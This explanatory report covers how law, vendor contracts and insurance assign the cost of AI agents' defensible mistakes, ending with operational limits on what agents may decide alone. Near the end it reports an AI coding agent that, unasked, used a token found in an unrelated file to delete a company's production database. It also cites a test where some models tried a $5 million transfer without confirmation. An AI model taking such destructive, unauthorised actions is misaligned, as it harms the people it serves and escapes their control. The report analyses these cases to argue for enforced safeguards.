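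*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the provider's duties on human oversight. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it. The provider must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. For example, if a bank gives a clerk twenty seconds per application, she will probably accept the agent's recommendation, however clearly the provider warned her against relying on it too much.

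The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The bank must also monitor the agent, tell applicants that it uses one, and keep the agent's logs for a suitable period of at least six months. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. The bank would need a named reviewer with the power to decide, a rule for when that person steps in, and a record of what happened. The shop's returns arrangement would fail this test because its returns manager was in charge only on paper and never saw the boots case.

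None of these duties requires every decision to be right. Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A provider could therefore breach the Act if its agent misread applications often enough, but not because of one reasonable misreading.

A deployer with reason to believe that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. A pattern of rejecting freelancers would probably not meet that condition, but a pattern of rejecting people who had been ill might, because it could amount to discrimination against disabled people. An employer that noticed this second pattern and kept using the system could break the Act, even if each rejection looked defensible on its own.

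These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A bank that buys its agent in early 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. Providers often replace the underlying model, so there are likely to be disputes about whether doing so counts as a significant change.

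The European Commission's *Article 86* would give the translator a right to an explanation. People can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them, if they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The translator would probably have to wait until December 2027, when the definition of high-risk that the article depends on starts to apply, although the Omnibus did not postpone the article directly.

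*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the decision. If the bank told the translator that her income was not "regular", she could reply that she earned money every month. But the article does not entitle her to a loan or compensation. She does not receive money from fines either, and those that the Commission's AI Office imposes go into the EU budget.

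The Act gives the boots customer less protection. It requires AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the EU did not postpone this duty. The customer would know that an AI had refused her refund, but she would still have to rely on her contract to get the money.

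### The right to involve a human

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers many AI decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law allows it. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

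The GDPR's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. The refusal of 180 euros for boots probably falls outside Article 22, because it did not change the customer's legal rights (the shop owed her the money all along) and the sum is not significant for most people. But the GDPR sets no minimum amount, so someone with very little money might have a better argument.

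A company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having someone else make the final decision. In the *SCHUFA* case, a lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA refused to reveal how it had weighted her data, citing trade secrets, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

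The Court was worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the refusal, and the lender would not know enough to do so. The same reasoning could apply to a software firm that runs a loan agent for a bank and recommends refusals that the bank's clerks nearly always accept. Judge Lin took a similar approach to Workday's software.

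The ruling does not specify how often a person must disagree with the software for the decision to count as theirs. A clerk who accepts 98% of the agent's recommendations may be approving them without reading them, or may have checked them all and found the agent reliable. A regulator would have to look at how the clerk works to tell which.

Article 22 does not require correct decisions either. The bank would violate it by automating refusals without a valid exception, or by giving the translator no way to reach a human. But the right to contest a decision suits defensible mistakes, because a reviewer can choose the other reading without finding that anything went wrong. The translator could send three years of tax returns and argue that income arriving every month is regular. The reviewer might still prefer the strict reading, and human review has weaknesses in practice.

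Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the Court in *SCHUFA*, interpreted this to include the reasons for a particular result, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. In a case that began when a phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month, the Court ruled in February 2025 that a company must explain, in understandable terms, the procedure and principles it actually applied. This standard is hard to meet with an agent based on a language model, because the reason it generates may not be what produced its decision.

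The GDPR also lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of its rules. If the bank had offered no human review, the translator would have to show that a reviewer would probably have approved her loan. The boots customer would face the same difficulty in a negligence claim.

### Colorado's rules on procedure and fault

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the old law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care and carry out yearly impact assessments. The new law drops both requirements and relies mainly on disclosure and review. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

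Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services, but not a shop's refunds. A bank or employer must tell people in advance that it uses automated technology. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's part in it. It must keep records for three years, compared with the EU's minimum of six months.

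The person can then ask the company to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision. These two rights correspond closely to two kinds of mistake, factual errors and misjudgements. If the agent used the wrong figure for the translator's income, she could have it corrected. If it used the right figures but judged her income irregular, she would need the human review, because the right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores.

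Colorado defines that review more precisely than the EU's rules do. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, look at the available primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. But a company has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could become a large loophole for cheap, frequent decisions.

As in the EU, a company breaks these rules by omitting a notice or review, not by making a defensible mistake. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time post, so the state is unlikely to investigate many individual refusals.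 The law does not let people sue over a missing notice.

Rejected job applicants can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. The state's new AI law requires courts in these cases to divide fault between the AI's developer and the company using it. Suppose a bookkeeper proves that an employer's AI unlawfully excluded disabled applicants by rejecting people with employment gaps, and a court awards her $100,000. If the court finds the employer 60% at fault and the software firm 40%, the employer owes $60,000 and the firm $40,000. The new law does not itself make either company liable for the whole amount, so she might lose $40,000 if the firm went bankrupt. The EU's product liability rules would let a victim collect the full amount from one company.

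The developer pays only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. If the employer had rejected applicants using an agent meant for scheduling interviews, the developer would normally owe nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues found that mock jurors sometimes moved an AI's share of the blame to the victim. Colorado's new law also deals with this problem. An AI system cannot receive a share of the blame there, and the law gives courts no new power to assign one to the claimant.

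Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that these liability rules may lead companies to keep the assessments the state no longer requires. That seems likely for larger companies, since an employer that tested its agent for bias is more likely to persuade a court to assign it less of the fault. The rules also give companies reason to worry about defensible mistakes, because they can comply with every disclosure rule and still face a discrimination claim like the one against Workday.

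### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal law on decisions by AI agents. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told lawmakers in April 2026 that the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive claims about AI and against AI-assisted fraud. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Ferguson argued the agency should not oversee AI as a whole.

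Under those existing powers, regulators cannot treat an agent as an independent actor. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices by "persons, partnerships, or corporations", and an agent is none of these. If an American shop's agent misled customers, any FTC action would have to be against the shop. California's section 1714.46 similarly prevents defendants in lawsuits from blaming an AI's autonomy.

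The FTC's rules on deception could be unusually strict about a word like "unused". Under its 1983 policy statement, if reasonable customers could understand a claim in more than one way and one meaning is false, the seller is responsible for that meaning. Suppose many customers reasonably take a promise to refund "unused" boots to include boots they have tried on indoors. A shop that always refuses those refunds may have deceived them, even though its own reading was defensible and it didn't mean to mislead anyone.

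The FTC is unlikely to take action over one pair of boots, but it can treat a small loss to many people as serious. Even then, the customers might not get their money back, because individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to recover money for them.

The FTC has also not shown how it would apply these rules to agents. The news site Forkast reports that the agency has not yet used its new AI policies against the behaviour of deployed agents. The AI AGENT Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would create a register of agents and put the FTC in charge of those that serve consumers, but Congress had not passed it when Forkast wrote.

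### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore wrote its rules specifically for agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026) presents the framework, which IMDA developed, as the first comprehensive guide to using agents responsibly in business. The framework applies to any organisation in Singapore that deploys an agent, so it would cover the boots refund as well as the loan and the job application.

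Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four areas. Companies should assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help the agent's users to act responsibly. The shop might decide which returns the agent can settle alone and name someone to answer for the agent's refusals. It could also test how the agent handles undefined words and teach its staff when to distrust a decision.

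Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Neither a defensible mistake nor a missing safeguard breaches the framework, and it gives customers no new rights. Customers might benefit indirectly if a court used it as evidence of what a careful company does. If the advice was widely known and cost little to follow, a company that had ignored it would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

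Voluntary guidance is also easier to update. IMDA launched the framework in January 2026 and had revised it by 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). By contrast, most of the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will not apply until the end of 2027.

### Named managers in British finance

British financial regulation holds individual managers responsible, as well as companies. Under the Senior Managers Regime, banks and other financial firms assign each area of responsibility to a named person. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can fine or ban a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

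In January 2026 the FCA launched a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of what AI means for retail finance. Mills told Health & Protection that the current rules assume that people make and approve decisions, and that "AI changes this". The review nevertheless does not recommend a separate AI rulebook. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the review found the existing framework sound, and that the FCA planned to publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the Senior Managers Regime will stay as it is, although the firm expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

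"Reasonable steps" needs clarifying because it is hard to define when an agent decides alone. The regime is generally considered robust when AI supports a human decision, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026). Aveni's *Mills Review findings*, a blog post from a software vendor, says the difficulty arises when people only approve or observe what the AI does, because real control is then hard to prove.

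A senior manager at the bank cannot reasonably read every application the loan agent handles, but she could make sure that someone tested the agent on freelancers, that staff followed up complaints and that the bank could switch the agent off. If she did, the refusal of the translator's application would put her at little risk. A defensible refusal also does not usually break any FCA rule, and the manager is liable only if the firm has broken one.

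The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor the results. A bank that saw its agent repeatedly turning away freelancers who could afford their loans, and did nothing, might break that duty. The senior manager would then have to explain what she had done about it.

The regime makes Elish's moral crumple zones less likely, because it holds responsible someone senior enough to change how the firm uses the agent. That advantage disappears if the senior manager has the title but no power to change the agent or turn it off.

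Punishing a manager does not directly help the translator, but if the bank is British, she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances and can order compensation without finding that anyone was negligent. It generally leaves lending decisions to the lender's commercial judgement, so she is more likely to get a proper reconsideration than the loan.

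## How contracts and insurance move the loss

When an AI agent makes a defensible mistake, the business using it usually has to pay first. The shop in the boots case can then try to recover its money from the software firm that built the agent, or from an insurer. Neither is likely to pay much, because software contracts rarely promise correct decisions and some insurers now exclude losses caused by AI.

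### What vendors promise

The shop has a contract with the software firm, and the software firm has one with the model developer, but the boots customer signed neither. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, quoted in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), notes that such contracts "do not bind consumers or regulators". They only determine who bears the cost once the shop has paid her.

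A warranty is a promise about a product, and a vendor that breaks it owes compensation. Anthropic promises business customers very little in its *Commercial Terms of Service*. It provides its models "as is" and expressly declines to promise that their outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free". OpenAI promised slightly more in the May 2025 version of its services agreement, warranting that its services would "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". A customer could complain under that clause if a documented feature did not work. But the agent's strict reading of "unused" would not break the promise, because no documentation explains what a shop means by that word.

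Anthropic and OpenAI both leave customers to check the results. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer must decide whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". OpenAI also provides its own agents, and its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers "responsible for actions" those agents take. Customers must give the agents clear instructions and suitable limits, and review what they do.

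If a shop used such an agent for returns, told it to use its own judgement and never checked its refusals, the shop would have trouble blaming OpenAI, which could reply that the shop had agreed to supervise the agent. The clause could also hurt the shop in a negligence claim by someone else, because a company that has agreed in writing to review its agent's actions can hardly argue that it saw no need to.

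If a customer does prove a breach, a cap limits how much it can recover. Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data. The limit also applies to claims for negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement had a 12-month cap too, and ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, reports the same cap in the version dated January 2026. The 2025 agreement lifted the cap for gross negligence, but that means extreme carelessness, so the exception is unlikely to cover a defensible mistake.

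An indemnity is a promise to cover what someone else has to pay to outsiders. Both developers indemnify business customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, such as copyright. Neither developer's terms include an indemnity for an agent's bad decisions.

Customers, however, give the developers a broader indemnity in return. Anthropic's customers must defend it against outsiders' claims related to the inputs they provide, unless the claim arises from Anthropic's own misconduct or breach. The returns policy and the boots customer's message are both inputs, so the software firm might have to pay for the model developer's defence if the boots customer sued the developer. OpenAI's 2025 agreement went further and covered claims related to any application the customer had built. The caps do not apply to either side's indemnities, so the software firm could owe the developer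 more than a year's fees over the boots customer's claim. The developer's liability for the agent's misjudgement would normally stay capped, because its indemnity covers only intellectual property.

### Why vendors avoid guaranteeing judgement

A vendor can reasonably promise that its agent will pay the right amount and keep a log, because it can test both. The vendor would have to predict how a tribunal will interpret the shop's policy to promise that the agent will read "unused" correctly, and the shop wrote that policy and can change it at any time.

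Such a promise would also be expensive. Suppose the software firm charges the shop 60,000 euros a year, and each year there is a 4% chance that the agent will misread a clause and cause a loss of 500,000 euros. The expected loss is 20,000 euros a year, so a firm that guaranteed the agent's readings would have to raise its price by at least a third. The shop might do better to spend a few hundred euros on clearer wording.

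The two companies could turn some judgements into specifications. They might agree on the right answers to 200 sample returns and have the firm warrant that the agent will get at least 190 of them right. Or the firm could promise that the agent will pass any case involving a word on an agreed list to staff. These promises are enforceable because anyone can check them, but they cover only ambiguities that somebody has already noticed, and a shop that knows to list "unused" could define the word instead.

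Frankfurt Kurnit adds that courts may scrutinize a disclaimer by a company that designed the agent or controlled it in practice. English courts can also refuse to enforce an unreasonable liability cap in a supplier's standard terms. Both points could help the shop against the software firm, especially if the firm had advertised an agent that could handle returns on its own. The shop would still need to show that the firm had broken a promise or been careless.

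### Which existing policies might pay

Insurance would not help much with the boots refund itself. If the shop has to pay the customer 180 euros, it is only returning money it should not have kept. Insurers generally don't cover such debts, because otherwise a shop could refuse every refund and have its insurer pay. The same is true if the agent wrongly refused refunds to thousands of customers, although some policies might cover the shop's legal costs.

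A claim by business clients is more likely to be insurable. Suppose the shop also handles returns for 40 shoe brands that sell through its website. The brands told the shop to accept returns "within 30 days" but did not say whether to count from order or delivery. The agent always counts from delivery. An arbitrator later decides that the brands meant the order date. By then the agent has accepted 5,000 late returns of boots that the brands could resell only at a loss of 100 euros a pair. The brands claim 500,000 euros from the shop.

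Professional indemnity insurance (called errors and omissions, or E&O, insurance in the US) fits this claim best because it covers mistakes in services to clients, but it may not pay for the loss from a defensible mistake. If the shop promised the brands only to take reasonable care, it may not have broken its promise. The insurer would pay lawyers to argue this, and if they won, the brands would bear the loss. If the shop promised to apply the brands' policies correctly, it owes them the money, but insurers often exclude promises that go beyond reasonable care. The shop therefore needs insurance that covers honest errors as well as negligent ones.

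General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. It would not normally cover the brands' purely financial loss. Cyber insurance mainly covers attacks and data breaches, and nobody attacked the shop. For several kinds of loss, the table shows which policy would be most likely to pay if it had no AI exclusion.

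| Loss | Most likely policy |
|---|---|
| The 180-euro refund | None, because the shop owed the money anyway |
| The brands' 500,000 euros | Professional indemnity |
| A visitor's injury after an agent misdirects a forklift | General liability |
| A rival's claim that the shop's chatbot called it a scam | General liability |
| A neighbour's order data that a maintenance agent deleted | Professional indemnity or cyber |

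Most of these policies were written without AI agents in mind. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), says traditional liability policies may cover AI losses because they do not exclude them. That helps a shop, but the coverage is not very secure. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report warning that policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputes over cyber and E&O claims. The law firm Fenwick compares the situation to the early days of cyber risk, when policies neither included nor excluded it. Insurers later added exclusions and began selling separate cyber policies.

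### The exclusions of 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces all three.

| Form | What the insurer no longer covers if generative AI caused it |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
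| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate policies for products and completed work |

The Insurance Services Office's forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system with "the ability to create content or responses" (*Exclusion*, 2025). An agent that runs on a language model meets this definition, even if its only job is to approve returns. If the shop's policy included CG 40 47, the shop would lose its cover for both the visitor's injury and the defamation claim. The narrower CG 40 48 would remove only the defamation cover.

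None of the three exclusions would affect the brands' claim, because general liability insurance already did not cover purely financial loss. Most decisions by business agents concern money, so the best-known AI exclusions make little difference to coverage for most defensible mistakes.

An exclusion from the American insurer Berkley matters more. It bars cover for claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Berkley designed it for E&O policies, among others, so it could leave the shop without cover for the brands' claim. The shop could not avoid the exclusion by blaming the mistake on poor supervision by its staff, because Insurance Journal reports that it also applies to the shop's procedures for using AI and any breach of a legal duty in using it. Another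 insurer, Hamilton, has excluded AI from some professional liability policies since 2024, and Insurance Insider reports that brokers have seen broad AI exclusions on policies for architects and medical facilities.

It is unclear how many businesses have lost cover. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) describes exclusions spreading through both general liability and E&O policies. But Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin had seen more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use them and expected rapid adoption, though she thought some insurers would hold back because broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell.

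The more confident claims tend to come from people who sell an alternative. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurer Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately. In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they add coverage for it. Her company, DLTASKOP, aims to provide the evidence insurers need to price AI risk.

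Courts will have to decide how far the exclusions reach. The ISO forms apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions. Suppose the agent recommends accepting a late return and a clerk approves it after reading the file. The insurer would say the loss arose out of AI, while the shop could say it arose out of the clerk's decision or the brands' unclear instructions. Courts often interpret unclear insurance terms against the insurer that wrote them, so the insurer could lose.

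John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lam defends exclusions by arguing that without them, insurers might refuse to cover some businesses at all, which is plausible for a new risk. But a shop that uses AI in most of its work may get little from a policy that excludes everything connected with AI.

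### Policies written for AI

Some insurers sell the cover that others are removing. Big “I” Virtual University's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes Testudo's policy as planned before its launch through Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The policy was meant for businesses that use other companies' AI, for instance in customer service. The shop could have bought it, but not the software firm, because the policy was not meant for businesses that build or modify AI systems.

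The planned policy covers injury, property damage, defamation, intellectual property claims and accidental disclosure of data. Its most relevant provision covers a third party's financial loss from "negligent acts, errors, omissions, misstatements, or misrepresentations arising from AI outputs". The brands' claim seems to fit, but the wording is ambiguous. If "negligent" describes only "acts", the policy covers any error, but if it describes the whole list, the policy may not cover a defensible mistake. A shop buying such a policy should have the insurer confirm in writing which reading applies.

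Testudo's policy is also "claims-made", so it covers claims that arrive while the policy is in force. This matters for misreadings because they may go unnoticed until a tribunal or arbitrator rejects them. If the shop cancelled its policy in 2027 and the brands claimed in 2028, the shop would probably have no cover, even though it was insured when the agent accepted the returns.

Munich Re and Armilla, which works with Lloyd's, also sell AI insurance. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million in October 2026 for a more hands-on approach. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor wants to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk. Blocking should work well when an agent pays out the wrong amount. A misreading like the one about 30 days will be harder to block, because Harbor's system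 would have to notice that the instruction had a second meaning.

### Who pays the 500,000 euros

Suppose the shop promised to apply the brands' policies correctly and therefore owes them the full 500,000 euros they claim. Its contract with the software firm caps the firm's liability at one year's fees, or 60,000 euros. The shop's professional indemnity insurance covers honest errors up to 1 million euros, with a deductible of 25,000 euros.

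The agent did what the contract described, so the software firm did not breach it and owes nothing. If the policy has no AI exclusion and the insurer treats the brands' claims as one, the insurer pays 475,000 euros and the shop pays 25,000.

The way the policy groups claims can change how much the insurer pays. The 40 brands lost an average of 12,500 euros each. If the losses were equal and the deductible applied to each brand separately, every claim would fall below the 25,000 euro deductible and the insurer would pay nothing. Many policies avoid this by combining claims that have the same cause. That helps the shop here, but it would hurt the shop if the losses were much larger, because the 1 million euro limit would apply to the combined total.

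If the software firm did break a promise, for example that its agent would refer undefined time limits to staff, the shop can recover its loss from the firm up to the cap. If the insurer has already paid the shop, the insurer can usually take over the shop's claim against the firm. The table is based on the insurer keeping what it recovers.

| Situation | Software firm pays | Insurer pays | Shop pays |
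|---|---|---|---|
| No broken promise, claims combined | 0 | 475,000 | 25,000 |
| No broken promise, separate deductibles | 0 | 0 | 500,000 |
| No broken promise, AI exclusion | 0 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Broken promise, claims combined | 60,000 | 415,000 | 25,000 |
| Broken promise, AI exclusion | 60,000 | 0 | 440,000 |

Even if the software firm is clearly in breach, the uninsured shop recovers only 12% of the loss. It could recover nothing if the contract also excludes indirect losses and a court decides that the shop's debt to the brands counts as one. The table leaves out the model developer because the developer did not promise accurate outputs and has no contract with the shop. If the shop could not pay the 500,000 euros and went bankrupt, the brands would bear most of the loss.

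### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that pays for an AI agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them, so it could do some of a regulator's work. Before selling a policy, it could require a business to test its agent, keep logs and send unclear cases to staff. It could also learn from one client's loss and warn the others.

Premiums would give the shop a reason to cooperate without a lawsuit or a new law. If the brands' claim has a 4% chance of arising each year, the insurer expects to pay 0.04 × 475,000 = 19,000 euros a year. If clearer instructions cut the chance to 1%, the expected cost falls to 4,750 euros. The insurer could then take 10,000 euros off the premium and still be better off, and the shop would spend 2,000 euros on the instructions to get that discount.

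But insurers have a reason to prevent only the losses they would have to pay for. If the agent wrongly refuses a thousand refunds for boots and hardly anyone complains, the insurer loses nothing. It might even prefer a strict agent, since the generous reading of "within 30 days" led to a claim. Private regulation would therefore protect business clients with lawyers much better than customers who are owed 180 euros.

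Competition may also weaken the insurers' demands. Testudo promised a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits", which makes the policy easier to sell but gives the insurer less influence over how clients use their agents. Harbor's plan to monitor agents continuously is much closer to regulation. Insurers' existing checks for cyber risk may not help, since Kenneally says standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents.

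Pricing is a more basic obstacle because insurers have few comparable claims to learn from. Suppose an insurer covers 100 shops for a year and receives no large claims. The yearly chance of a large claim could be 0.1% per shop, but it could also be 3%, which would still produce a year with no large claims about 5% of the time. If each claim is for 475,000 euros, the expected yearly cost of covering one shop is 475 euros in the first case and 14,250 in the second. More years of data would normally narrow the range, but companies may have replaced their AI models several times by then.

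Lawsuits so far give insurers little evidence about how often an AI agent will make mistakes such as misreading a returns policy. Insurance Journal cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But according to McMullin, most AI litigation so far has concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and statements to investors.

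Correlated errors make the problem worse, because many clients may use the same model. Suppose an insurer charges 1,000 shops 25,000 euros each and collects 25 million euros. It expects about 40 claims a year, which would cost 19 million. If a new version of a popular model starts misreading a common phrase at 100 of the shops, the insurer owes 47.5 million for those claims. It could limit its total payout for errors in any one model, but then clients would lose cover when many of them needed it at once.

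AI agents are still insurable despite these problems. The shops would not all use the same wording, and an insurer could start with low limits and take on clients that use different models. It could also charge more while it gathers data, as McMullin expects some insurers to do. Until then, a shop that wants to avoid the 500,000-euro loss will get more protection from asking the brands when the 30 days begin than from its contract with the software firm.

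## Limits on what an agent may decide alone

A business can prevent some costly misjudgements by deciding in advance what an AI agent may do without a human. The shop in the boots case could cap the refunds its agent pays, give it access only to the returns system, or define "unused". These limits have drawbacks, usually extra staff time or slower service. They also can't cover every case, so the agent still has to stop and ask when it meets one that nobody anticipated. Recent tests suggest that agents do this unreliably.

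### Written authority and value ceilings

A written authority sets out which decisions the agent may make and up to what value. Suppose the shop lets its agent approve refunds of up to 200 euros and sends larger ones to a clerk. This limit caps what one bad approval by the agent can cost, but the shop has to pay a clerk to handle every larger refund, including the many that the agent would have got right.

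A ceiling on single decisions does little to limit the losses from repeated ones. An agent that misread a clause could approve 1,000 refunds of 180 euros, each below the ceiling, and cost the shop 180,000 euros. A daily limit of 5,000 euros would stop the agent after 27 such refunds in a day, but it would also delay valid refunds in the busy week after Christmas.

Neither ceiling would have helped the boots customer, because the agent refused to pay her. The limits therefore need to cover refusals too. For example, the shop could let the agent refuse a refund on its own only if the item fails a condition that the policy defines.

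Ceilings work best when the payment software enforces them. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on tasks that an agent should sometimes decline. In one task, the user asked for a transfer of $5 million from a personal account that held $4,825.33. Three models tried to send the money without asking the user to confirm, and only the low balance stopped them. A ceiling in the payment tool would block such a transfer by design. But it wouldn't stop an agent from promising a customer in writing a refund above the ceiling, and the shop might have to honour that promise under the rules on apparent authority.

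### Separate credentials and the PocketOS deletion

Software usually proves it has permission to do something by presenting a token, which works like a password. If each task has its own token, an agent that misjudges one task cannot damage the others. An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, shows what can happen when a token isn't limited to one task.

According to PocketOS founder Jer Crane in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work for the company on 24 April 2026. It was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing. It came across credentials that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this, it used a token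 it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The volume held the production database, which customers were using, and deleting it took nine seconds.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirms the main facts. The agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like any reason an agent generates afterwards, this may not be what produced the decision. The deletion was not a defensible mistake in any case, because a competent engineer would have checked what the volume contained.

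Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether customers could restrict a Railway token. Crane writes that they couldn't, so every token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that the token in question had the broadest access available. He admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious.

Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes are mostly limited in where they work, not in what they can do there. If PocketOS needed the token to manage domains for its live service, a token for that environment alone might still have been able to delete the live database. A token that could only manage domains would have been safe. So would a token that worked only in staging, as long as the agent could not find a stronger one.

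With either of those tokens, the agent would still have wrongly decided that deleting a volume was a good way to fix the problem, but Railway would have rejected the request. Written instructions offer less protection, because the agent has to apply them with the same judgement that failed. Crane says his project had explicit safety rules. One rule that the agent quoted banned destructive "git" commands, which manage versions of code, unless the user requested them. Read literally, it did not cover a request to a hosting company. Crane concludes that the systems carrying out a request have to enforce the limits, and the incident supports his conclusion.

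Somebody has to create, store, renew and cancel separate credentials, and an agent will sometimes get stuck because it lacks a permission it needs. The credentials also limit the harm from a bad judgement without preventing one, so a returns agent with narrow access could still refuse to take back the boots.

### Irreversible actions and delays

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. That Saturday, people were arriving to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of the bookings. For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It later did, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

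The damage was so sudden because Railway gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume on its website, but deleted the volume at once when a program sent the request directly. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to programs, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident.

A business can also list irreversible actions that an agent may never take without approval. The list should describe effects instead of particular commands, so that "permanently destroying data" covers both a git command and a request to Railway. The shop's list might include deleting order records and paying money into a new account. Refusing a refund can be harder to reverse than it looks, because a customer who believes the refusal may wear the boots outdoors or throw away the receipt.

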